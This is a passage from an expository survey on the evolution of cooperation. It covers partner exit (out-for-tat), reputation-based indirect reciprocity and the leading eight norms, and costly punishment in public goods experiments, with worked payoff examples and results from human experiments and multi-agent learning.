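Vanberg and Congleton (1992), in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit*, called this rule a "moral program" and simulated it against other strategies. They argued that morality and self-interest are compatible if players can leave, and if we treat morality as a general disposition and compare its payoff with those of other dispositions. Around the same time, Nahoko Hayashi named the rule out-for-tat, the name most researchers now use.

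A player can also decline to play. Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, argued that this option can raise total payoffs and favour people who intend to cooperate. It does so if cooperators are more willing to play than defectors, because cooperators then meet one another more often. Orbell and Dawes thought cooperators would be more willing, since people tend to expect others to behave as they would themselves.

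An older worry was that groups would lose their cooperators if members could leave, because cooperators earn less than defectors in a mixed group and so have more reason to go. Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984), in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, derived this prediction and tested it in experiments, but cooperators did not leave more often than defectors.

Athena Aktipis's Walk Away rule (2004) applies the idea to players who move around a grid. A player stays with a partner who cooperates and leaves after a defection, so it needs no record of past partners. Under this rule, cooperators settle into pairs and defectors spend more time alone. Mobility had seemed to threaten cooperation in earlier models, as Gibbons and colleagues recount, because defectors moved quickly from one cluster of cooperators to the next. Walk Away works less well where partners are scarce,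 because a player who leaves may wait a long time for another partner.

### How defectors fill the pool of available partners

In *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016) analysed a simple model in which some players always cooperate and the rest always defect. Both types leave a partner who defects, because defectors also prefer to be paired with a cooperator. A pair of cooperators stays together with probability δ after each round, and every other pair splits up. Everyone without a partner enters a pool and is paired at random for the next round.

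Let p be the share of cooperators in the pool. A defector is back in the pool after every round, so it earns bp a round on average. A cooperator who finds another cooperator keeps that partner for 1/(1 − δ) rounds, while a bad match lasts only one round. The share of rounds that a cooperator spends with another cooperator is therefore

p / [p + (1 − δ)(1 − p)],

and the cooperator earns b times this share, minus c.

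With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the two types earn the same when p is about 0.61, so 39% of the pool are defectors. But defectors make up only 9% of the population, because most cooperators are in lasting pairs and stay out of the pool. Both types then average about 1.8 points a round, compared with 2 if everyone cooperated.

This mixture is stable. If defectors become more common, the pool gets worse, which hurts them most because they draw a new partner from it every round. If they become rarer, the pool improves, and a lone defector among cooperators earns 3 points every round. Out-for-tat therefore never eliminates defectors completely. It protects the player who leaves but frees the defector to exploit somebody else. TFT can eliminate defectors because it keeps them tied to partners who have stopped cooperating.

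Cooperation also needs longer relationships than it does under TFT. In this model it survives only if 1 − δ is less than (b − c)²/(b + c)². In the example, δ must be above 0.75, compared with 1/3 under TFT. Even then, cooperators die out if they start below about 9% of the population.

Still, an individual usually does better by leaving than by staying to retaliate. Someone who stays with a committed defector and defects in return earns nothing until chance separates them. With the numbers above, returning to the pool and cooperating earns more than nothing if at least about 5% of the pool are cooperators.

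### Why new partners may have to start by defecting

If players know nothing about a new partner's past, they cannot all cooperate from the first round. A newcomer could defect, leave at once and do the same to the next partner, earning b in every round while everyone else earns b − c. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard remedy, in which both players defect at the start of every relationship and cooperate only with a partner who stays. Game theorists call this opening the trust-building phase, and players build trust during it by staying.

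In the example, one opening round of defection is enough. Players who use it average 1.8 points a round, while someone who goes through the opening round, defects in the second and then leaves averages 1.4. One round is enough whenever δ(b − c) is at least c, which here means a δ of 0.5 or more. Shorter relationships require a longer opening.

Even so, when Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 with and without the option to leave, cooperation was at least as high with it at every combination of b/c and δ they tried. Averaged over b/c ratios from 1 to 6, cooperation was 42% higher, though they warn that this figure depends on where the range stops. Part of the reason is that populations escape universal defection more easily when players can leave. A strategy that defects and then leaves earns the same as ALLD, so it can spread by chance. Once it has spread, a strategy that defects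 once, stays, and then cooperates with any partner who also stayed can invade, however short relationships are.

In an earlier version of the paper, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) compared leaving with permanent retaliation as responses to defection. Retaliation held defectors' payoffs down better when defectors were very rare, because it kept each one in a single unprofitable relationship. Leaving did better when defectors were more common, because they then mostly met one another in the pool. When both kinds of conditional cooperator were present, those who left earned more than those who retaliated wherever cooperation was going to win. The readiness to leave can disappear by drift if players never meet a defector, as can the readiness to retaliate.

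### What people do when they can leave

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 264 students in Beijing, with payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1. In one group, pairs stayed together with probability 5/6 after each round. In a second, people could also choose to leave their partner. In a third, everyone got a new partner every round.

| | Average cooperation | First 10 rounds | Rounds 51 to 60 |
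|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 72% | 64% | 80% |
| Option to leave | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| New partner every round | 32% | 39% | 28% |

The option to leave therefore reduced cooperation compared with fixed pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the simulations. One likely reason is that the students were ready to reciprocate from the first round, so fixed pairs did well immediately, while the simulated populations spent long periods recovering from collapses. Sixty rounds were too few for the students' habits to collapse in that way.

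People also left less readily than the model assumes. They chose to stay with a cooperator 92% of the time and with a defector 53% of the time. Cooperators whose partner had just defected left only a third of the time. Some of those who stayed retaliated, and others kept cooperating. The model predicts 82% cooperation at this δ, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to people staying in these bad matches.

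Leaving a partner matters more when people have no other way to single out a defector. In *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (2011), David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis placed 785 people recruited online in networks. Each person made one choice that applied to all neighbours, so retaliating against one meant hurting the rest. Cooperating took 50 units per neighbour from the player and gave each neighbour 100. Cooperation held steady when people could reconsider 30% of the possible ties each round. It declined when the ties were fixed or reshuffled at random, or when people could reconsider only 10%.

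People seem to adjust their behavior to how easily others can leave. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (2022) reports that people who thought others could easily find new partners reciprocated more and punished less.

### Being chosen and being expelled

Partner choice rewards cooperation in ways other than leaving. People may compete to attract good partners, and a group may expel a member.

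Competition for partners can make even unconditional help worthwhile. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) points out that if observers prefer helpful partners, the helper can benefit from being chosen for a profitable relationship, even if the person choosing doesn't return the favour. This works only if the choosers want a partner to cooperate with, since a defector looking for a victim would also pick someone helpful.

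Expulsion is harsher, because it cuts someone off from a whole group at once. Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman tested it in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005). Members of a group decided how much to contribute to a fund that benefited everyone, and could vote to move a member to a separate, less lucrative group. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what people had available, and earnings were well above those of groups that could not expel anyone. Since most people contributed to avoid expulsion, few had to suffer it. (Punishment by fines, which takes points from the punisher too, has a more mixed record.)

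### Learning agents that pick their partners

Agents that only maximise their own payoff can also learn to cooperate when they choose their partners. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience. In each round every agent picked a partner, who could not refuse, and the two played one prisoner's dilemma. Agents saw only each other's last move. Agents paired at random instead soon learned to defect.

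With partner choice, the agents first learned to defect, then to pick cooperators and exploit them. After about 5,000 training episodes, exploitation began to fall because the victims were learning to retaliate. By 15,000 episodes, most agents played TFT and most encounters were cooperative. For part of the training, the ALLC agents earned the most, because others often picked them and the TFT agents limited defection.

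Later work made fewer generous assumptions. In Leung and Turrini (2024), *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, 20 agents could stay with their partner or leave for a random new one, but couldn't choose a specific partner. Without instruction, many learned out-for-tat, which means staying with cooperators and leaving defectors. They learned this before they learned to cooperate. The rule is easy to learn because any agent benefits from staying with a cooperator. Cooperation settled at about 85%.

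*Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) removed the public record, so agents knew only how others had last treated them. Exploitation then became the most common outcome, and mutual cooperation stayed below 50% even with an improved training method. Letting one randomly chosen agent watch each game raised mutual cooperation above 90% in a population of 30.

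However, longer records of a potential partner's past moves delayed cooperation in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), where 32 agents could see one, five or ten of those moves. Defectors could use the longer records to find unconditional cooperators (ALLC), whose records contain no defections, while a retaliator's usually contains some. With only the last move visible, defectors could not tell the two apart and often picked a retaliator by mistake.

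Mutual cooperation fell further, to below 30%, when agents knew their partner's identity and last move. A defector had to learn to exploit only one victim, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. When agents could see five or ten past moves, cooperation recovered to above 50% because they relied more on a partner's behavior and less on its identity.

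Leaving bad partners may also fail to produce cooperation when agents are too similar. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, studied learners that each cooperate with some fixed probability and adjust it after every episode. If they always stay or always switch, they end up defecting. Under out-for-tat, cooperation rises in two-round episodes if the variance of these probabilities across the population exceeds 2c/b. When all learners are alike, a new partner is no better than the old one, so switching does not help them learn to cooperate. With b = 3 and c = 1, the variance would have to exceed 2/3, which is impossible because its maximum is 1/4. Longer episodes relax this condition. Developers who train copies of a single agent together therefore can't rely on exit to make them cooperative.

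### Switching costs and cheap identities

Leaving protects an agent only if it has somewhere better to go. A monopoly's customer can leave only by going without the product. High switching costs have a similar effect, but a moderate cost can help cooperators because it falls more heavily on defectors, who change partners far more often.

Suppose a player in Zhang and colleagues' model loses k points on each visit to the pool, perhaps in time spent searching. If nearly everyone cooperates, a cooperator visits the pool about once in ten rounds and averages 2 − 0.1k points per round. A defector visits it every round and averages 3 − k. Defecting stops being worthwhile once k exceeds about 1.1. Cooperators then average about 1.89, more than the 1.8 they earn when k is zero, even though nobody receives the lost points.

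A similar problem arises when people can discard their public reputations. A seller who cheats and reopens under a new name escapes any boycott. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, show that much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. In the example, defecting saves a player 1 point, and a newcomer loses 3 points when an established player withholds cooperation for one round. One round of dues therefore deters anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of still being in the market next round.

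Honest newcomers lose the same 3 points. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other arrangement does significantly better as long as people can replace their names for free. An entry fee would let established players trust newcomers, but it would keep out people who expect to gain little. Friedman and Resnick also propose free pseudonyms that each person can obtain only once, so that traders stay anonymous but cannot start again under a new name. This condition is harder to meet with software agents, because an operator can create a new copy for almost nothing unless something ties each copy to its owner.

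### Newcomers and honest mistakes

The objection that exclusion hurts innocent people is therefore correct, and some of this harm is unavoidable when people can easily take new identities. Even if no one deliberately imposes dues on newcomers, a newcomer enters a pool in which 39% are defectors, compared with 9% of the whole population, so others have reason to be wary of her.

Cooperators who defect by mistake suffer too. If Ann defects by accident and Bob leaves, both return to the pool, and each loses about 1.8 points in the example. Bob would often do better to consider how long they have been together. If 1% of moves go wrong, a defection in the first round comes from a committed defector more than 98% of the time. A defection after many rounds of cooperation is almost certainly a mistake, so he should stay. Staying is risky, though, because a patient exploiter may cooperate first and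 defect later, as Tranquilizer did in Axelrod's second tournament.

Expelling someone by vote needs more care than leaving, because a mistaken expulsion ends all of that agent's relationships instead of just one. A public record can also shut an agent out, without any vote. In Anastassacos and colleagues' simulation, a tit-for-tat agent that had just retaliated against a defector was less likely to be picked in the next round, because the others saw only that it had defected.

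## Reputation and the problem of justified defection, from 1998

A public record of past behaviour can help people pick partners, and it can also sustain cooperation among people who meet at random and never meet again. Ann helps Bob because he helped somebody else, and a third person may later help Ann because she helped Bob. This is called indirect reciprocity, as opposed to direct reciprocity, in which Ann helps Bob because he helped her.

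Most models use a one-sided donation game, in which two people meet and one, the donor, decides whether to help the other, the recipient. Other people see or hear about the decision and revise their opinion of the donor. Defecting here means refusing to help.

### Image scoring

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1998 that cooperation can evolve through reputation under a simple rule called image scoring. Each person's score rises by one point when they help and falls by one when they refuse (Milinski, 2016, *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*). People help those whose score is positive.

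Claus Wedekind and Milinski tested the idea in 2000 with eight groups of ten Swiss students, who played under pseudonyms. A donor could see all the recipient's earlier decisions and could give up 2 francs so that the recipient got 4. The students knew that recipients could not repay them. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had higher average scores than those who got nothing.

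The trouble with image scoring is that refusing to help a defector lowers the refuser's own score. Suppose there are four people, b = 3 and c = 1, and each person's reputation depends only on their latest decision. Dan always refuses, so his reputation is bad. Bob always helps. Ann and Carol are discriminators, who help only people with good reputations.

Ann meets Dan and refuses to help him, which keeps her at 0 points but gives her a bad reputation. Bob meets Dan and helps, which leaves him at −1 with a good reputation. Carol then meets Bob and helps him, so he finishes with 2 points. When she meets Ann, she refuses, so Ann finishes with 0. Refusing Ann gives Carol a bad reputation too, and the next discriminator she meets will refuse her. Defectors keep their advantage unless others refuse to help them, as Ann did, but she finishes 2 points behind Bob, who helped one.

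Refusing Dan saved Ann 1 point and lost her 3. Suppose she gets one chance to receive help before her next decision. Refusing a defector then loses her points on average if the chance of meeting a discriminator who knows about the refusal exceeds c/b, which is one in three here. In repeated pairs, ALLC spread through a population of TFT players by luck, but under image scoring, selection favours it. Once ALLC is common, ALLD can invade. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) credits this criticism to Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein in 2001 and to Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd in 2003.

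Errors can spread bad reputations even when there are no defectors. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) give equations for how opinions change. The equations imply that only 34% of opinions end up good when everyone is a discriminator who judges others by a single past act, 2% of intended help fails, and observers misjudge 2% of what they see. This happens because bad opinions lead to refusals, which lead to more bad opinions.

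### Which refusals to excuse

The obvious remedy is to treat Ann's refusal as justified. Robert Sugden's idea of standing, which contrite TFT applies to a pair of players, also works for a whole population. People lose their good standing only when they refuse someone in good standing.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined every combination of 256 ways of judging a donor and 16 ways of deciding whom to help. The judgments were based on the donor's decision and the reputations of the donor and recipient. Only eight of the 4,096 combinations both kept cooperation high and were evolutionarily stable, according to Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. Researchers call these the leading eight and number them L1 to L8.

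Under all eight, helping a good person earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation. They differ over how to judge people who deal with someone bad. The table gives the donor's new reputation in those cases, with image scoring for comparison.

| | Good donor refuses a bad person | Bad donor refuses a bad person | Good donor helps a bad person | Bad donor helps a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
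| Image scoring | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| L1 (standing) | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| L2 (consistent standing) | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| L3 (simple standing) | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| L5 | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| L6 (stern judging) | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| L7 (staying) | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| L8 (judging) | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

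The first column shows what image scoring lacks. Under any of the eight rules, Ann refuses Dan, keeps her good reputation, gets help from Carol and finishes with 3 points. Bob's result depends on the rule. Under simple standing, he still finishes with 2 points, slightly fewer than Ann. Under stern judging, helping Dan ruins Bob's reputation, so Carol refuses him and he finishes with −1.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that agents that learn from their payoffs can also keep to all eight rules when they nearly always know each other's reputations and value a payoff in the next round at more than c/b of a payoff now. TFT likewise requires δ > c/b.

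In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) worked out which rules are stable when everyone shares the same opinions but mistakes happen. Their conditions reproduce the leading eight and also cover cases where people can give up some of their own payoff to punish others.

Peña and colleagues let judgements depend on the partner's move as well, which gives 1,048,576 combinations, and tested them in the prisoner's dilemma and other games. The combinations that did best were all "consistent", meaning that people approve of exactly those who act as they themselves would. Of the leading eight, only L2 and L6 are consistent. All eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma, but the six inconsistent ones can fail in other games.

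The stag hunt, where R is greater than T, shows why. A discriminator who punishes a bad partner gets T if that partner is cooperating to make amends, whereas ALLC gets R. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, ALLC also keeps its good reputation, so it can invade. Only L2 is stable in all the games when errors are very rare. A designer who knows that an agent will face only prisoner's dilemmas can ignore this result, but any other designer has a reason to prefer L2.

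### How one disagreement spreads

All of this assumes that people agree about each other's reputations. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped that assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, which Laura Schmid included in her thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021).

Under stern judging, one misreading can turn several people against each other. Suppose that Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan all use this rule and think well of one another, until Carol misreads one of Bob's decisions and decides that he is bad. She refuses to help him and considers this justified. The other three still think Bob is good, so they now think Carol is bad. Ann then refuses to help Carol. Bob and Dan approve, but Carol still thinks well of herself, so she decides that Ann is bad too.

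Under L4, L6, L7 and L8, a single disagreement can split the population into two camps whose members approve of each other and condemn everyone in the other camp. The split is permanent even if nobody makes another mistake. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, the population always recovers from a single disagreement, though under L2 it can take a long time.

With repeated errors, stern judging loses all its information. Let g be the share of opinions that are good. Ann approves of Bob if he helps someone she thinks is good or refuses someone she thinks is bad, so she approves when they hold the same opinion of the recipient. If their opinions are independent, they agree with probability g² + (1 − g)². If Ann also gets a judgement wrong with probability α, then g settles where

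g = α + (1 − 2α)[g² + (1 − g)²].

Without errors, g = 1 is a solution, in which everyone thinks well of everyone. With any error rate between 0 and 1/2, the only solution is g = 1/2. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) notes that Satoshi Uchida and Tatsuya Sasaki proved this in 2013 for any strategy or mix of strategies. A committed defector therefore has the same reputation as a committed cooperator.

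Hilbe and colleagues simulated all eight rules. Observers misread 5% of decisions and missed 10% of those that didn't involve them. The first three columns of figures show how often discriminators thought well of each type in a population split equally between discriminators, ALLC and ALLD. The last column shows how much of the time discriminators made up the population when people could copy successful strategies, with b = 5 and c = 1.

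| | Good opinions of discriminators | Good opinions of ALLC | Good opinions of ALLD | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 88% | 97% | 8% | 30% |
| L2 | 57% | 63% | 10% | 89% |
| L3 | 90% | 96% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | 87% | 95% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | 65% | 70% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6 | 50% | 51% | 50% | 0% |
| L7 | 86% | 95% | 5% | 24% |
| L8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Under L3 to L6, defectors can earn a good reputation by refusing to help one another, and ALLD dominated the population more than 99% of the time. L8 survived half the time, but only because its users thought everyone was bad and never helped. L1, L2 and L7 sustained some cooperation, and L2 did best, but even under these three rules people usually helped less than 70% of the time.

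Except under L8, ALLC has at least a slightly better reputation than the discriminators. When people disagree about who is bad, every refusal to cooperate looks unjustified to somebody, and ALLC never refuses. This is a milder form of the old problem with image scoring.

Private opinions also change which rule looks best. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) finds that observers with private opinions must approve of helping a bad person, because otherwise cooperators lose their good standing whenever someone disagrees with them about a recipient. L1, L3, L4 and L7 meet this condition, and are the same four rules that ALLC can invade in a stag hunt when reputations are public. L2 does not meet it, which helps explain why L2 discriminators resist ALLC so well but consider each other good only 57% of the time.

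### Getting people to agree again

The most direct fix is for everyone to share the same verdict on each person. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) cites work showing that institutional records and gossip can each produce this consensus. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, describes *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) as a calculation of how much gossip is enough. A shared verdict on Bob can still be wrong, but everyone then regards refusing to help him as justified, so the people who refuse don't damage their own reputations. This depends on people trusting the institution or the gossip.

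Forgiveness helped TFT cope with noise, but it mostly fails here. Schmid distinguishes two kinds. If people sometimes help a person they think is bad, cooperation rises slightly in some cases, but the leading eight still fail to evolve. If they sometimes privately change a bad opinion to a good one, cooperation falls under all eight rules, because private forgiveness creates more disagreement. For example, Ann may forgive Carol while Bob still thinks Carol is bad.

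Forgiveness works better with a rule that ignores the recipient's reputation. Schmid's "generous scoring" always approves of help and excuses any refusal with the same fixed probability, so observers can agree about Ann even if they disagree about Dan. In the four-person example, if two refusals in three were excused, Ann's expected loss from refusing Dan would fall from 3 points to 1, which is what she saved by refusing. Two in three is also the limit on forgiveness for generous TFT. Schmid proves that generous scoring is a Nash equilibrium against every possible alternative.

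Graded reputations are another way to limit the effect of mistakes. In Schmid's model, each person keeps a numerical score for everyone else, adjusts it after every observation using one of the leading eight rules, and treats people who score above a threshold as good. One misreading then rarely changes how anyone behaves. Four of the eight rules evolved and sustained high cooperation even with considerable noise. The rules that worked did not let bad players regain a good reputation too easily.

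Michel-Mata and colleagues have observers judge a person on more than one past act. Under their simplest successful rule, "look twice, forgive once", an observer samples two acts and gives the person a good reputation if at least one was good. If the observer would approve of a single act 96% of the time, both acts look bad, and the person gets a bad reputation, only 0.16% of the time. With 2% error rates, about 99.8% of discriminators' opinions of each other are good, under either image scoring or stern judging. A stricter observer who requires both acts to be good does worse than one who looks only once.

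The rule was stable against ALLC and ALLD under all four ways of judging that Michel-Mata and colleagues tried, and for benefits between 1.5 and 10 times the cost if error rates were not too high. It also remained stable when some players used image scoring and others used stern judging. When players could choose how many acts to look at, they usually settled on the smallest number above one, even though looking at more was free. Well-informed players were more likely to think well of others, and less-informed players could take advantage of this by sometimes refusing to cooperate.

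Exploiters can still gain from people who look twice by occasionally refusing to help. Ignoring errors, someone who helps at random with probability p has a good reputation with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and therefore earns b[1 − (1 − p)²] − cp. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is highest at p = 5/6. Someone who helps at this rate refuses one request in six, keeps a good reputation 97% of the time, and averages 2.08 points, compared with 2 for a cooperator. The gain is small, and Michel-Mata and colleagues found that a mixture of tolerant and strict discriminators can remove it. A harder problem is that, under stern judging with private opinions, a few people who look twice cannot invade a population of defectors, because too many of the defectors have good reputations.

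### Do people credit a justified refusal?

Milinski and colleagues tested this directly in 2001. In each of 23 groups, six people played alongside a seventh whom the experimenters had secretly told to refuse every time. Nearly everyone would be expected to refuse to help such a player. Those who did should be penalised for it if people use image scoring, but not if they use standing. Over 16 rounds, others penalised them almost as often as image scoring predicts. Also showing on screen how the refused person had behaved made no obvious difference. Many of those who refused the uncooperative player were more generous to others afterwards, as if they knew they had a reputation to repair.

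Milinski suspects that standing requires too much information. To know whether Ann's refusal of Bob was justified, Carol has to know whether Bob's last refusal was justified, which depends on whom he refused, and so on. If she doesn't know about one of these refusals, she can be left unable to decide. Missing a few decisions matters less with a total score, because a score of +15 would still be clearly positive.

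In later experiments, people were more sensitive to context. In *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) gave donors no information, told them how the recipient had behaved, or told them both that and how the recipient's earlier partner had behaved. Cooperation was highest with the most information, and people who had refused a bad person got more help than people who had refused a good one. In *Reputation based cooperation*, Swakman and colleagues (2016) found that participants used the extra information even when they had to pay for it, mainly to find out why someone had refused. But Aljaž Ule and colleagues found that, among people who helped conditionally, those who considered only past behaviour outnumbered those who also considered its context by about two to one.

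People who do consider the context tend to excuse a justified refusal without praising it. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) found that people rated it as neither good nor bad, which the researchers saw as a departure from the theory, which requires a good rating. People's judgments may be closer to the theory than this suggests. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (2025) reports an experiment with three levels of reputation. Helping always moved a donor up one level, refusing usually moved the donor down one, and refusing a bad person left the donor's reputation unchanged. With only two levels, these rules are exactly L1, in which a donor who refuses a bad person keeps their current reputation, whether good or bad.

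People's ratings of someone who refuses to give may still differ from how they treat that person. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors from 0 to 100. Donors who had refused a bad recipient scored about 16 points higher than those who had refused a good one. But when asked whom they would give money to, the participants favoured the donors who had refused a good recipient, with odds about three times as high. No money was at stake in these choices. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for the reversal and recommend repeating the test with real payments.

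## Punishment in human experiments, from 2000

Ann can refuse to help Dan without hurting anyone else, but a member who stops contributing to a shared project, such as maintaining a common well, hurts everyone who uses it, including those who did their part. Since about 2000, economists have tested whether groups can instead sustain cooperation by letting members spend some of their own earnings to reduce a free rider's.

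### Why withholding cooperation fails in groups

The usual test is the public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to more than two players. In the most common version, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared fund. Each token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to every member, including its contributor. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Each person ends the round with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything.

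Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol contribute everything and Dan contributes nothing. Dan gets 44 tokens and the others get 24. If Ann follows TFT and stops contributing, Dan's earnings fall to 36, still more than the 32 he would get if everyone contributed. Ann also gets 36. Bob and Carol fall to 16, less than if they had kept their tokens, so they have good reason to stop too.

If Ann, Bob and Carol all threatened to stop contributing forever, a self-interested Dan would contribute as long as δ was at least 1/2. The threat fails against a committed free rider, and carrying it out leaves each of them with 20 tokens a round instead of 24. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) argues that punishment becomes useful in this case because it lets a group direct its retaliation at one person.

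An early version of the best-known experiment, Fehr and Gächter (1999), uses the same reasoning to explain why contributions decline in groups that cannot punish. Many people will contribute if others do, but they can respond to a free rider only by free riding too, so a selfish minority can make contributions fall across the whole group. In twelve earlier experiments without punishment, people first contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens on average, but by the last round 73% of them contributed nothing.

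### Adding a punishment stage

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) added a second stage to each round. After seeing what the others had contributed, each group member could assign them punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round. Assigning one point to a person cost the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten cost 30 tokens.

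In Zurich, 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four, while others joined a new group every round. The table shows their average contributions out of 20.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

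In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the people in fixed groups contributed all their tokens. If everyone cared only about money, punishment would have made no difference. Nobody would punish in the last round, so nobody would contribute in it, and by backward induction the same would be true of every earlier round.

Most punishment went to those who contributed least. In the fixed groups, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which took away about two thirds of their earnings for the round. People who held back tokens and were punished contributed more in the next round 89% of the time in fixed groups and 78% in changing ones. Contributions also jumped as soon as the punishment stage was added and dropped as soon as it was removed, so people seem to have expected others to punish.

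In 2002 Fehr and Gächter repeated the experiment with a simpler price for punishing. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* describes how a player gave up 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. Contributions again rose over time with punishment and fell without it. Fehr and Gächter called such punishment "altruistic punishment" because the punisher loses money and gets nothing back.

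*The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* (2013) cites an experiment in which people punished about as much when punishment stayed hidden until the game was over as when it was visible during the game. Hidden punishment came too late to change how anyone played, which is evidence against the idea that people punish mainly to improve a free rider's future behaviour.

Higher contributions don't necessarily make a group richer, because both the punisher and the punished lose tokens. In the 2000 experiment, groups with punishment earned less at first than groups without it. When membership was fixed, groups with punishment earned more from the fourth round on, and about 20% more by the last round. When membership changed, they earned more only in the last two rounds.

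### Second-order free-riding

With the 2002 prices, Ann can make free-riding unprofitable by spending 5 tokens, which reduces Dan's earnings from 44 to 29. She ends that round with 19 tokens, while Bob and Carol keep their 24. If Dan then starts contributing, Ann, Bob and Carol each earn 8 more tokens in every later round, so Ann soon recovers what she spent. But Bob and Carol gain just as much without spending anything. If the group breaks up after one round, Ann never recovers her 5 tokens.

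Toshio Yamagishi pointed out in 1986 that a system of punishment is itself a public good. People who contribute but leave punishment to others are second-order free riders. According to *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (2021), cooperators who don't punish can replace those who do, and defectors can then replace the cooperators. Punishers can also disappear by random drift while nobody defects, as tit-for-tat players can.

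One solution, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed in 1992, is to punish people who fail to punish. In their model, this can keep cooperation stable in large groups. But it can stabilise any other behaviour equally well, even one that harms everybody, as long as people punish deviations from it.

People leave punishment to others less than the theory predicts. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) found that people who tended to free ride punished low contributors about as much as conditional cooperators did. Under threat of punishment, these free riders contributed and then punished those who contributed less. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that the agents most willing to punish are the most cooperative.

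The price of punishing still affects how many people do it. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) followed punishment through successive "generations" of participants, who received advice from earlier ones. When punishing was free, many people did it in every generation. In one series where it cost the punisher 1 cent, punishment had vanished by the fourth generation. It later recovered, and between three and seven people in each generation punished. Because there were so few series, a few pieces of unusually strong advice may explain much of the recovery.

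### Sharing the burden

Coordination can give every cooperator a reason to help punish. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol agree to spend 2 tokens each on punishing Dan, but only if all three join. Together they take 18 tokens from him, which leaves him with 26. If Carol refuses, nobody punishes him. She saves 2 tokens but loses the 8 extra tokens per round that Dan's contributions would have brought her, so refusing leaves her worse off if the group lasts. In a similar 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, punishers first signal their willingness and act only when enough others have signalled too.

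Groups can also pay for punishment in advance. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* (2022) calls this pool punishment and distinguishes it from peer punishment, where individuals punish each other directly. If each member of the example group paid 1 token a round into a punishment fund, full cooperation would leave everyone with 31 tokens instead of 32, even though there would be nobody to punish. But the group could see at once who hadn't paid, whereas under peer punishment nobody can identify a second-order free rider until someone defects.

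Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared pool and peer punishment in a 2010 model. Peer punishment did better unless the fund also punished people who contributed to the public good but not to the fund. With that rule, pool punishment displaced peer punishment, and the fee kept punishers from disappearing by drift, as a steady inflow of defectors does for TFT players.

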